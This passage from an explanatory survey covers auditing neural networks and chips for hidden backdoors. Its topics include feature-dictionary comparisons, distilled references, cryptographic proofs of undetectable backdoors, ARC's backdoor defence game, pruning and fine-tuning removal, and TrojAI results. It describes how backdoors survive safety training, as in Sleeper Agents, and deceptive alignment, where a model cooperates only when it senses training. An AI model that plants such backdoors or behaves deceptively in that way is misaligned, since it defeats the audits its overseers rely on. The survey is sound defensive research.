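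A bigger problem for an auditor is that the researcher used the trigger labels to choose the best entry from up to 30,720. The researcher also had no control model fine-tuned on data containing "2024" without learning to write unsafe code, so the entry might only detect a phrase that fine-tuning had made familiar, as in the false detections that Petrowitsch and colleagues found. The result is good evidence that subtracting activations works better than placing them side by side, at least for this type of crosscoder, but weaker evidence that an auditor could find an unknown backdoor this way.

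### Comparing a model with a panel

When no ancestor is available, an auditor can compare features instead of weights. Separately trained models can learn similar features even though they store them in different neurons. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) uses a panel of other models to identify common features.

They first train one large sparse dictionary, the atlas, on four models that read the same text. For any passage, the atlas gives a list of active features, z. To audit a fifth model, they fit a matrix D that predicts its activations h from the panel's features. Whatever the panel can't predict is the residual,

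r = h − Dz.

A second dictionary, trained only on this residual, then lists what is unusual about the fifth model.

Wu and Che planted three hidden objectives in each of two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One objective was to promote an invented brand of dessert. They collected answers that showed the objective and answers to control prompts, then trained a residual dictionary on both. They ranked the dictionary's entries by how much more active they were on the answers that showed the objective. An entry for the planted objective came first in all six runs. The relevant entries were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on those answers as on the controls, depending on the objective. On Mistral, the highest-ranked entry for the planted objective came only 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

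As with the Diff-SAE, the ranking used examples of the hidden behaviour. The result shows that the residual isolates a planted objective well once someone has elicited the hidden behaviour, but not that an auditor would notice the objective in a model that is behaving normally. The objectives also came from small LoRA adapters, and the auditing games showed that behaviours developers add this way may be easier to find than ones from a model's main training.

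Wu and Che give no false-alarm rate for clean models, and much of what the panel fails to predict is harmless. The panel left 59 per cent of the variation in activations unexplained for the original Mistral model and 73 per cent for the original Qwen model, neither of which had anything planted in it. The residual dictionaries trained on ordinary text had 2,939 and 6,723 active entries. An auditor with no specific suspicion to test would have to search all of them.

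One group of Qwen's entries concerned emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and law and order. When the researchers suppressed these entries, the share of Qwen's social-issue answers that stressed law and order fell from 100 to 42 per cent. So the entries affect Qwen's behaviour, but nobody planted them, and they are unusual only by comparison with this panel. Wu and Che note that the same entries might have looked normal if the panel had included more closely related models.

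### References that the auditor trains

An auditor can also make a reference from the suspect model by distillation. The auditor trains a new model, the student, to imitate the suspect's outputs on trusted inputs. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the student is unlikely to learn the backdoor, so it should behave like the suspect with the backdoor removed. Defenders can use such a student to replace the suspect, but here the auditor uses it only for comparison.

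The auditor compares the student's answers with the suspect's, because their weights won't match unless the student started as a copy of the suspect. Suppose the suspect is a road-sign classifier that agrees with its student on 98 per cent of ordinary pictures. With the right patch on every picture, the suspect always answers "speed limit" while the student still reads most signs correctly, so they disagree on almost everything except speed-limit signs. The auditor can search for such a patch by following the gradient of the disagreement. Unlike ordinary trigger inversion, this search doesn't require a guess about the payload.

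False alarms are likely, because a student never copies its teacher perfectly. The search will also find patches that exploit harmless differences between the two networks. To learn how large these differences usually are, the auditor would need clean pairs of teachers and students. The comparison can also miss a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary topic. If that topic comes up in the distillation prompts, the student may learn the backdoor too, and the two models will then agree. Szablewski and colleagues passed quirks from teacher to student this way.

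A developer who has the fine-tuning data can make a closer reference by fine-tuning the base model again on only the data they trust. Both fine-tuned models then start from the same base model, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the data left out. A developer can afford to repeat a short round of fine-tuning this way, but not a large model's initial training.

### When the reference has the same backdoor

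All of these comparisons can fail if the hidden computation is already in the reference. Suppose a base model's weights are W + B, where B is the backdoor, and fine-tuning adds F. The difference is

(W + B + F) − (W + B) = F,

and the backdoor has vanished from it. Activation differences don't cancel so exactly, because fine-tuning may strengthen or weaken an existing backdoor, but an auditor can't rely on that. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume a clean base, as Puschner and colleagues assume a clean design.

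This gap is realistic because many fine-tuned models descend from a few public base models, so one poisoned base could pass its backdoor to thousands of others. The Gaperon triggers described earlier were in the models' initial training text, so comparing a fine-tuned Gaperon with its base could miss them. The auditor would need a version from before the model was trained on the poisoned text, and only the developer is likely to have one.

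A panel is safer if its members have little in common. But developers use much of the same web text, and some train their models on other models' answers, so the same poisoned examples could reach several panel members. Wu and Che accept that anything shared by the whole panel will look normal. Even one poisoned member might be enough to hide a backdoor, since the atlas learns from all the members together. The atlas records how strongly each model uses each feature, so an auditor could look for features that only the suspect and one panel member share, but this helps only if the trigger appears in the text the models process.

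### Training records in place of a design file

A developer could keep records that serve some of the purposes of a chip's design file. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations check where their models come from, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend protected design files, access controls and change logs for chips. For a model, the simplest record is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a customer can confirm that the delivered model is the one the developer tested. This check can detect changes that an employee or a website made afterwards, but a model that already had a backdoor when the developer computed the hash will pass.

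An auditor who has already found a suspicious behaviour can use checkpoints, the copies of the network that developers save during training, to find when it began. If the behaviour persisted once it appeared, the auditor can find the first of 1,000 checkpoints that has it in about ten tests, by halving the range each time. The auditor can then examine the data used between that checkpoint and the one before it. This method requires a known trigger or payload, because otherwise the auditor doesn't know what to test each checkpoint for.

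A reproducible training run would come closest to a design file, because the auditor could use it to determine what every weight should be. The developer would record the code, the data and their order, the random numbers and the exact order of the arithmetic. The auditor could then start from one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the weights match the following checkpoint bit for bit. A mismatch would show that something outside the record had changed the model.

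Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original, so the auditor would probably check only a sample. If someone tampered with one stretch out of 1,000 and the auditor repeats 50 at random, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of catching it. Sampling works better for chips made from the same altered masks, because every chip contains the trojan. If the hardware can't reproduce the arithmetic exactly, the auditor has to allow small mismatches, which could let a small deliberate change go undetected.

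Exact reproduction also can't catch poisoned data in the training record, because repeating the training would recreate the backdoor. The auditor would have to find the poison in the data itself. Engineers can review a chip's design before manufacture because the design labels each cell with its function. But an auditor could get the correct value of every weight from a training record without learning what any of them does.

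## Are there hidden computations that no efficient audit can find?

The audits described so far fail for practical reasons, such as a dictionary that is too small or a missing reference, so a better method might succeed. But cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can build a backdoor that defeats every efficient method, including ones nobody has invented yet, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. There is also a theory of when defence is possible, which depends heavily on the model's capacity.

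### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of undetectability that later papers build on. Suppose an auditor receives a model trained either by an honest procedure or by one that plants a backdoor, with the procedure chosen at random. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can identify which procedure was used noticeably more often than a coin toss would. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

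A backdoor can be undetectable to an auditor who sees only the model's outputs (black-box), or even to one who can inspect its weights (white-box). White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve. For example, an auditor who can only run the model might miss an added network that detects a trigger, but one with access to the weights would see it.

Each proof assumes that a particular problem from cryptography or statistics has no efficient algorithm, as experts believe. It then shows that an efficient detector could be used to solve that problem. If somebody found an efficient algorithm for the problem, the proof would no longer rule out an efficient detector.

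Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable from its outputs, and certain simple networks a backdoor that is undetectable even with access to the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that detecting its backdoor in the weights of an image classifier is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of deep networks, backdoored and honest models can be so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell them apart.

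Guo and colleagues, who hid one network inside another, proved that deciding whether any key would unlock a hidden network is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. This is a weaker kind of result because it concerns only the worst case, and typical cases may be easy. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) relies on a different NP-complete problem that modern software can often solve quickly.

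### A game between an attacker and a defender

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier task at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley. They describe it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

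1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a clean function f from some class, such as all networks of a given shape.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random ordinary input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more ordinary inputs, and must accept or reject.

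The defender wins if it accepts the clean pair, if it rejects the backdoored one, or if f* breaks the rules in step 3. A defender that guesses wins half the time.

The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of a million inputs. An attacker who saw x* first could choose a clean f that outputs 1 on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. The backdoor would then give x* the same output as almost every other input. In both cases the defender would see a function with one special input, plus an unrelated random input, and no test could do better than guessing.

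Under the actual rules, f* almost always has to output 1 on x*, so the defender can reject whenever the output is 1 and will be wrong roughly one time in a million.

### Capacity and defence

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class. This measure of capacity is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve every score above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single score either answer but can't approve the lower of two scores and reject the higher. For neural networks, ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

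For a class with VC dimension d and a backdoor that affects a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. (Neither bound falls below one half, because the defender can always guess.) If d is one million and the backdoor affects one ordinary input in a billion, the best guarantee is between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent. If it affects one in a million, the attacker can hold the defender's chance of winning to about one half.

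The attacker takes a million inputs that the class can label in any pattern, assigns them random labels, and flips the label on the trigger. The result is just another random pattern, so the other 999,999 labels give no information about the flipped one. A class that can represent arbitrary exceptions can therefore represent a malicious one. This flexibility resembles spare capacity, but the VC dimension measures everything an architecture could represent, not the capacity a trained network has left over.

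For a model with eight billion parameters, the guarantee beats guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 240 billion. The defence may work better in practice, because networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, and ARC points out that a defence based on learning would benefit too.

### A small case of the voting defence

The defence behind the 1 − 15dε guarantee trains replacements for the suspect function, like the distilled students in the previous section, but on deliberately small samples. Suppose a bank's classifier approves or rejects credit scores from 1 to 10,000. The class contains every rule that approves at most two ranges of scores, so its VC dimension is 4. The clean rule approves everything above 6,000. The trigger is a randomly chosen score, 2,417. The attacker's rule also approves the ten scores from 2,411 to 2,420, so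 ε is 10/10,000, or 0.001.

The defender receives the attacker's rule and the score 2,417. The defender draws 200 random scores, records the rule's answer for each, and fits the simplest rule that matches those answers, placing each cutoff halfway between neighbouring samples that got different answers. The chance that the 200 scores include none of the ten whose answers the attacker changed is 82 per cent. In that case, the fitted rule rejects 2,417, as the clean rule would.

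The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Even if we count every sample that contains a changed score as a wrong vote, a majority of 15 votes is wrong about once in 450. When the majority is right, it rejects 2,417 while the suspect rule approves it, so the defender flags the input.

If the defender receives the clean rule instead, votes are wrong only for scores near the cutoff of 6,000. The fitted cutoff is off by about 25 points on average, so a vote on a random score is wrong about 0.25 per cent of the time. A majority is wrong at most twice as often as a single vote, so the false alarm rate stays below about 0.5 per cent.

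The sample has to be large enough to fit the cutoff accurately but small enough that it probably contains no changed scores. With 2,000 scores, the fitted cutoff would be off by 2.5 points, but 86 per cent of samples would contain a changed score, from which the replacement might learn the backdoor. With 20 scores, few samples would contain one, but the cutoff would be off by 250 points. A class with a larger VC dimension generally needs larger samples, so a backdoor has to be rarer for the samples to miss it.

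An attacker who could choose the trigger would beat this defence by picking 5,995 and lowering the cutoff to 5,990. That also changes only ten scores, but samples of 200 are too small to locate the cutoff that precisely, and slightly more than half the votes would match the attacker's rule. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### When the defender has limited time

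The general version of the voting defence uses a learning method that takes exponential time. But some classes of functions are efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can nearly always find a close approximation to any function in the class from random labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote instead.

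Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million. If the trigger's path has *a* tests in the clean tree and *b* in the attacker's, the trees give different answers on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. For the trees to differ on fewer than one input in a trillion (about 2^−40), at least one path must have 20 or more tests.

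In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input meets 20 or more questions at most 0.1 per cent of the time, so a tree where the given input goes that deep is almost certainly the attacker's. The defender only has to count the questions on that input and reject if there are 20 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. A natural extension would flag any input that produces an unusual pattern at some gate of a logical formula, much as chip engineers look for rarely used logic. But the paper includes a counterexample by Thomas Read. Read's formula has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate receives every pattern on at least one in eight random inputs. Simplifying the formula would expose the backdoor, so a defence of this kind might have to simplify the function first.

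Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every polynomial-size circuit, even when told which input to check.

An efficient defender has enough information here but too little computing time to use it. A circuit with a million gates takes about 45 million bits to describe, so the VC dimension is at most 45 million. If the circuit has 100 input bits and the backdoor affects only one of the 2^100 inputs, the earlier formula implies that a defender with unlimited computing time would almost certainly win. An efficient defender has the same circuit but can't work out the answer from it in the time available. It is an open question whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of their size.

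### Who could plant such a backdoor?

The proofs that hold even when the auditor has the weights apply only to narrow classes of model. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs cover networks with one hidden layer built from random features. Bogdanov and colleagues allow deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix. Their backdoor only makes two different inputs look nearly identical to the network, while most attackers would want to choose the payload freely. They mention other work that extends to language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, and the method is far from practical.

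Choudhary and colleagues come closest to ordinary practice, since they use standard image classifiers. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one whose weights also contain added random noise. An auditor might therefore still notice the noise, which would be suspicious if honest suppliers seldom add any. The backdoor also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer with a good benchmark could notice.

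All these attackers control the weights or the training procedure. According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, someone who only poisons data has less power. The proof covers attacks in which the rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. In these attacks, the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If training on 500 poisoned examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with 500 labelled examples of the same kind can obtain it by running the same training.

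Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was just a secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The result is of limited help to an auditor because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and a dormant backdoor provides none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction.

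None of this work shows that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors. ARC thinks training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuit construction. It considers a trained network that is obfuscated in a looser sense more plausible, because researchers already struggle to understand most networks.

ARC is interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it sees signs of being in training and to stop when those signs are missing. Such a model's triggers would depend on its reasoning instead of chance, so the voting defence might fail. Replacements trained in a similar way might develop the same behaviour. ARC suggests that a developer could compensate by using the training record, much as the attacker's secret key would make the circuit backdoor easy to detect.

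### How far guarantees reach today

An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden computation needs a proof that covers every input, including untested ones. Hadad and colleagues prove statements of this kind about circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce a given behaviour. They run a copy of the circuit beside the full network and use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance for every input in a region.

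On four small image models, circuits chosen by testing sample inputs stayed faithful throughout the region in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases. The proven circuits stayed faithful every time and were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling. Each region contains only inputs close to a known one, so the proof would not cover a trigger that looks quite different from all the known inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

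Greenspan and colleagues call for limits on reconstruction error, but these are still a goal. They hope to derive these limits from renormalisation, the method physicists use to ignore fine detail while keeping track of its large-scale effects.

ARC is trying to estimate how often a network does something rare by reasoning from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an event that requires three independent conditions, each true on one input in a million. Random testing would need about 10^18 inputs to see the event once. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. A trigger made of several rare conditions has the same structure.

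ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that an algorithm could use to estimate the network's average output at least as well as random testing in the same time. People might not be able to understand the explanation. It could be hard to find even if it exists, so ARC also proposes building it up alongside the network during training.

So far the method works best on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Using roughly as much computation as a million test runs, the method could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-100-million event to within 30 per cent. These estimates are not proofs, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem.

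Even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. The largest model in ARC's *AlgZoo* that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers. They have put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model that does the same for ten numbers, but have not fully understood it.

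## Can the spare room be removed instead of searched?

A defender who can't find a hidden computation may still be able to deny it space, or damage it without knowing where it is. Chip designers deny it space by packing the layout tightly before sending it to the foundry. The buyer of a neural network gets finished weights that may already contain a backdoor, and so has to remove capacity afterwards and hope that this removes the backdoor too.

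### Filling the gaps in a chip

A chip's layout has rows of sites for logic cells, and designers leave some sites empty to make room for the wiring. A foundry that wants to add a trojan needs empty sites for the trojan's gates and free tracks for its wires. Designers normally put filler cells in the empty sites, but fillers compute nothing, so an attacker can delete them without affecting the chip.

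Built-in self-authentication instead uses working logic cells, which the designer connects into an extra circuit used only for testing. After manufacture, the chip feeds this circuit a fixed series of inputs and condenses the outputs into a short signature. If the foundry removed some of the cells to make room for a trojan, the signature should be wrong.

Several papers, including the one that proposed this, claimed that no trojan fits once a layout is full beyond some threshold. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, tested that claim with a contest on six cryptographic circuits, laid out for a 7-nanometre process. Fourteen defending teams registered and four qualified. The 23 designers on those four teams spent an estimated 3,240 hours on the work, and the three attackers spent about 1,080. Neither side could use fillers or spare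 cells, and the defenders' layouts had to meet every timing limit and manufacturing rule.

The organisers measured free space by counting free wiring tracks and "exploitable regions", which are groups of at least 20 adjacent empty sites. Cells covered 53 to 84 per cent of the sites in the original layouts and 88 to 95 per cent in the fullest defended version of each circuit. On one of the hardest circuits to defend, only the winning team removed every exploitable region. No team eliminated all the empty sites or free tracks on any circuit.

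For each circuit, the attackers had six trojans, which leaked secrets, caused faults or wasted power. Each trojan increased the number of cells by less than 0.5 per cent. The attackers' software had three modes. The most cautious used only existing gaps. The second mode reclaimed space first, by deleting unnecessary cells and shrinking oversized gates. The aggressive mode did this twice and also moved the circuit's own cells.

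The aggressive mode inserted all 36 trojans into every defended layout, including the winning team's layout with no exploitable regions. There, the attackers inserted a trojan that leaks secrets without breaking any manufacturing rules. Most of the other insertions did break rules, and one violation can make a chip unmanufacturable. After the contest, the attackers improved their software and retried it on the top three teams' layouts. Insertions with no violations rose from 1 to 18 out of 108. The attackers estimated that fixing the remaining violations by hand could bring 84 per cent of insertions to zero violations, compared with 45 per cent for the contest software.

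Knechtel and colleagues conclude that the threshold claim is wrong. Their contest is weaker evidence against self-authentication, because none of the teams built a self-testing circuit. But the attackers made much of their room by packing the working circuit more tightly, and a self-test that covers only the added cells might not detect that. Nobody manufactured the altered chips, and the trojans were not designed to escape inspection afterwards.

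Superposition gives someone who attacks a neural network a similar option, since a new routine can share neurons that are already busy.

### Pruning silent neurons

Reese and colleagues observed that backdoors had the most room in TrojAI's networks when the network was far larger than its task required. A developer can respond by choosing a smaller network, and a buyer can try pruning, which deletes parts of a finished network.

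In fine-pruning, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2018, the defender runs the network on clean inputs and ranks the neurons in a layer by their average activity. The defender deletes the least active neurons first, stops when accuracy starts to fall, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. In some cases this reduced the attack success rate to zero and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 per cent.

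Deleting silent neurons removes a backdoor only if the backdoor has neurons of its own. In the earlier design for computing ANDs with shared neurons, no neuron would look silent. If the defender deleted half of the neurons at random, about 12 or 13 of the 25 or so that detect a given pair would remain, and their combined signal would halve. This would weaken every useful AND as well as the trigger detector.

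The training after pruning matters more in this case. Clean data exercises the useful ANDs, so training on it can repair them, but nothing in the data repairs the trigger detector. This probably explains why pruning and retraining work better together than either does alone. Liu and colleagues added the training step because their own shared-neuron backdoor had survived pruning.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tested the idea that backdoors in language models occupy fewer parts of the model than general abilities do, since attackers usually add them by narrow fine-tuning. It tried five pruning methods, removing up to 90 per cent of the parts or weights. When the pruning removed whole attention heads or feed-forward layers, the idea held for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. A backdoor added during a model's initial training might be less concentrated.

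A defender who knows where a backdoor came from can prune much less. One defence compared in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) sets half the weights in a LoRA adapter to zero, about 0.15 per cent of all the model's weights. This makes sense only if the backdoor arrived with the adapter.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, usually to save memory. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also compares rounding to four bits with other defences. A rough calculation suggests that such rounding would not erase a backdoor that consists of many tiny changes.

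The neuron in the earlier example has 10,000 inputs and typical weights of 0.01. The attacker changes every weight by 0.0001, which adds 1 to the total for the trigger pattern. A four-bit weight can take 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −0.03 to 0.03, they are 0.004 apart, or 40 times the attacker's change.

Rounding wipes out the change to most weights. But about one weight in 40 is close enough to a rounding boundary that the change pushes it to the next value, which moves it by the full 0.004. That happens to about 250 weights, and 250 × 0.004 is 1, so the trigger's signal survives. Rounding also adds random error of about 0.12 to the total, which is too little to hide the signal.

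Coarser rounding adds more error, but it adds the same error to useful features that share the neuron. Real backdoors may be more fragile than this one, especially if they depend on a precise threshold, so the calculation shows only that rounding doesn't reliably remove small, widely spread changes.

### Training the model further

Further training on clean data changes the weights that affect the model's answers to that data. If a backdoor has its own ReLU neurons and they stay inactive on this data, their gradient is zero and training barely changes them. A backdoor that shares neurons with useful features is easier to disrupt, because any change to those features may affect it too. In principle, pruning and further training should therefore each work against backdoors that the other misses.

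Ordinary backdoors fade under clean fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), representative backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds. But the researchers also found that an attacker can make a backdoor last longer, and that training methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills helped such a backdoor persist.

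Safety training is the most important test because most language models go through it anyway. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model write code with security holes, then used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. The backdoor stayed active, as *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more security holes after safety training than before, perhaps by chance or because it had become better at coding. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models. This fits the idea that spare capacity protects backdoors, but large models also differ from small ones in other ways.

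### Distilling it into a smaller model

A defender can also replace the suspect model with a student distilled from it. The student doesn't reuse the old weights, so it doesn't matter whether the backdoor shared neurons with the model's normal functions. A smaller student also has less spare capacity.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors in language models don't transfer effectively from teacher to student, but that an attacker can design one that does. It also cites evidence that biases visible in a teacher's ordinary answers can pass to the student, so distillation is less useful against a hidden behaviour that also affects those answers.

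Defenders of image classifiers have used a less drastic version, which keeps the suspect model and repairs it with guidance from a teacher model. Reese and colleagues cite one such method that needs only 5 per cent of the clean training data.

### How well removal worked in TrojAI

In TrojAI's mitigation rounds, the organisers gave each team's software a model, sometimes with a few examples, and took back a treated version. They then tested it on clean and triggered inputs that the software had not seen. Their main measure, fidelity, is

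(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

If a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so the first factor counts as 1.

For classifiers of street signs, Reese and colleagues report the following results.

| Treatment | ASR afterwards | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
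|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning reduced the clean models' accuracy to 51 per cent. This is a serious drawback, because a defender who can't tell which models are trojaned would have to prune them all. Correcting activations did much better (Reese and colleagues also give its fidelity as 0.94), but it leaves the backdoor in the weights. It uses a second network to adjust the activations while the model runs. The team trained that network on 288 classifiers, half of them trojaned, and few defenders will have a comparable collection.

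Other teams changed the model itself. SEAM trains the network on randomly labelled pictures until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then reteaches the task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. MergeGuard is closer to the chip designers' approach. It simplifies the functions between neighbouring layers until the layers can be merged. This removed up to 15 per cent of the parameters in transformers without reducing accuracy.

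Backdoors were much harder to remove from language models. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time. Its models scored about 58 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The entry that weakened the backdoors most cut the triggers' success rate to about 40 per cent, but its models scored only 25 per cent on MMLU, the same as guessing among four options.

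Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. Even after a treatment that appears to work, a defender can't be certain that the model is clean.

### Removal without detection

For some simple tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor with a guarantee of success, even if no efficient method can detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

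Suppose the right answer is always twice the input, and inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The attacker's model is correct except in a narrow range around 7, covering 1 per cent of inputs, where it outputs 0. To get an answer for 7 without querying the model there, the defender picks a random point, say 5, and another on the same side of 7, say 2. The model outputs 10 and 4, and the line through those two points gives 14 at 7.

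The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Each point therefore has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the bad range, and a line is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. The median of several dozen lines is almost never wrong.

The formal guarantee is that the defender gets essentially the same answers whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. This holds for every input, including one the attacker picked, whereas the voting defence described earlier works only if the trigger is chosen at random. The defender only queries the model, so it doesn't matter how the backdoor is spread over the neurons.

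In exchange, the defender has to assume that the true answers to the task are close to a simple function and that inputs follow a known, uniform distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues cover three kinds of function:

- For a linear function of n numbers, errors can grow by a factor of 20n. With 1,000 numbers, an answer accurate to within 1 requires a supplied model that is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. The defender needs no labelled data. A refined version reduces the growth and stops the attacker from biasing the average answer, but it needs some labelled data and assumes that errors in the true labels are innocent.
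- For a polynomial of degree d, the defender fits a curve through d + 1 points, and errors can grow by about (nd²)^d. With 100 numbers and degree 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring constants.
- A Fourier-heavy function takes yes-or-no inputs and is a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". None of the terms may be very small. This class includes shallow decision trees.

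In the Fourier-heavy case, the defender queries the model to find out which terms matter, then estimates their sizes from trusted labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model gives the defender the terms that belong to the true function, so the attacker can't affect the result. But for trees about ten questions deep with 1,000 input variables, the model can be wrong on at most about one input in a million, again ignoring constants.

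A defender with enough labelled data could always train a new model, so cleaning the old one is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources. It does for linear functions and such trees. Nobody has shown that a language model's task is close to any of these classes, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work on real models.

### What else goes with the spare capacity

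Pruning, further training and distillation all use clean data to determine what to keep, so they can also remove abilities that the data doesn't exercise. Suppose a model needs some skill, such as recognising a rare drug interaction, once every 100 million tokens. A defender who prunes whatever is inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that skill in use. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would need it 10,000 times daily.

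TrojAI's fidelity score could easily miss such a loss, because it measures accuracy on ordinary test data. Adding examples of rare skills to the clean data would protect the skills the defender thinks of. But a general-purpose language model would need a long list of examples to cover everything its users might want, so heavy pruning is much better suited to a classifier with one narrow task.

Defenders also have no agreed measure of how much capacity they can safely remove. Adler and Shavit point out that their lower bounds limit pruning, quantisation and distillation, because a network made too small must lose some of the features it computes. To use that limit, a defender would need to know how many features the model computes and which of them anyone needs. Chip designers can at least count the empty sites in a layout, but in the contest a layout with no exploitable regions still had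 room for a trojan.
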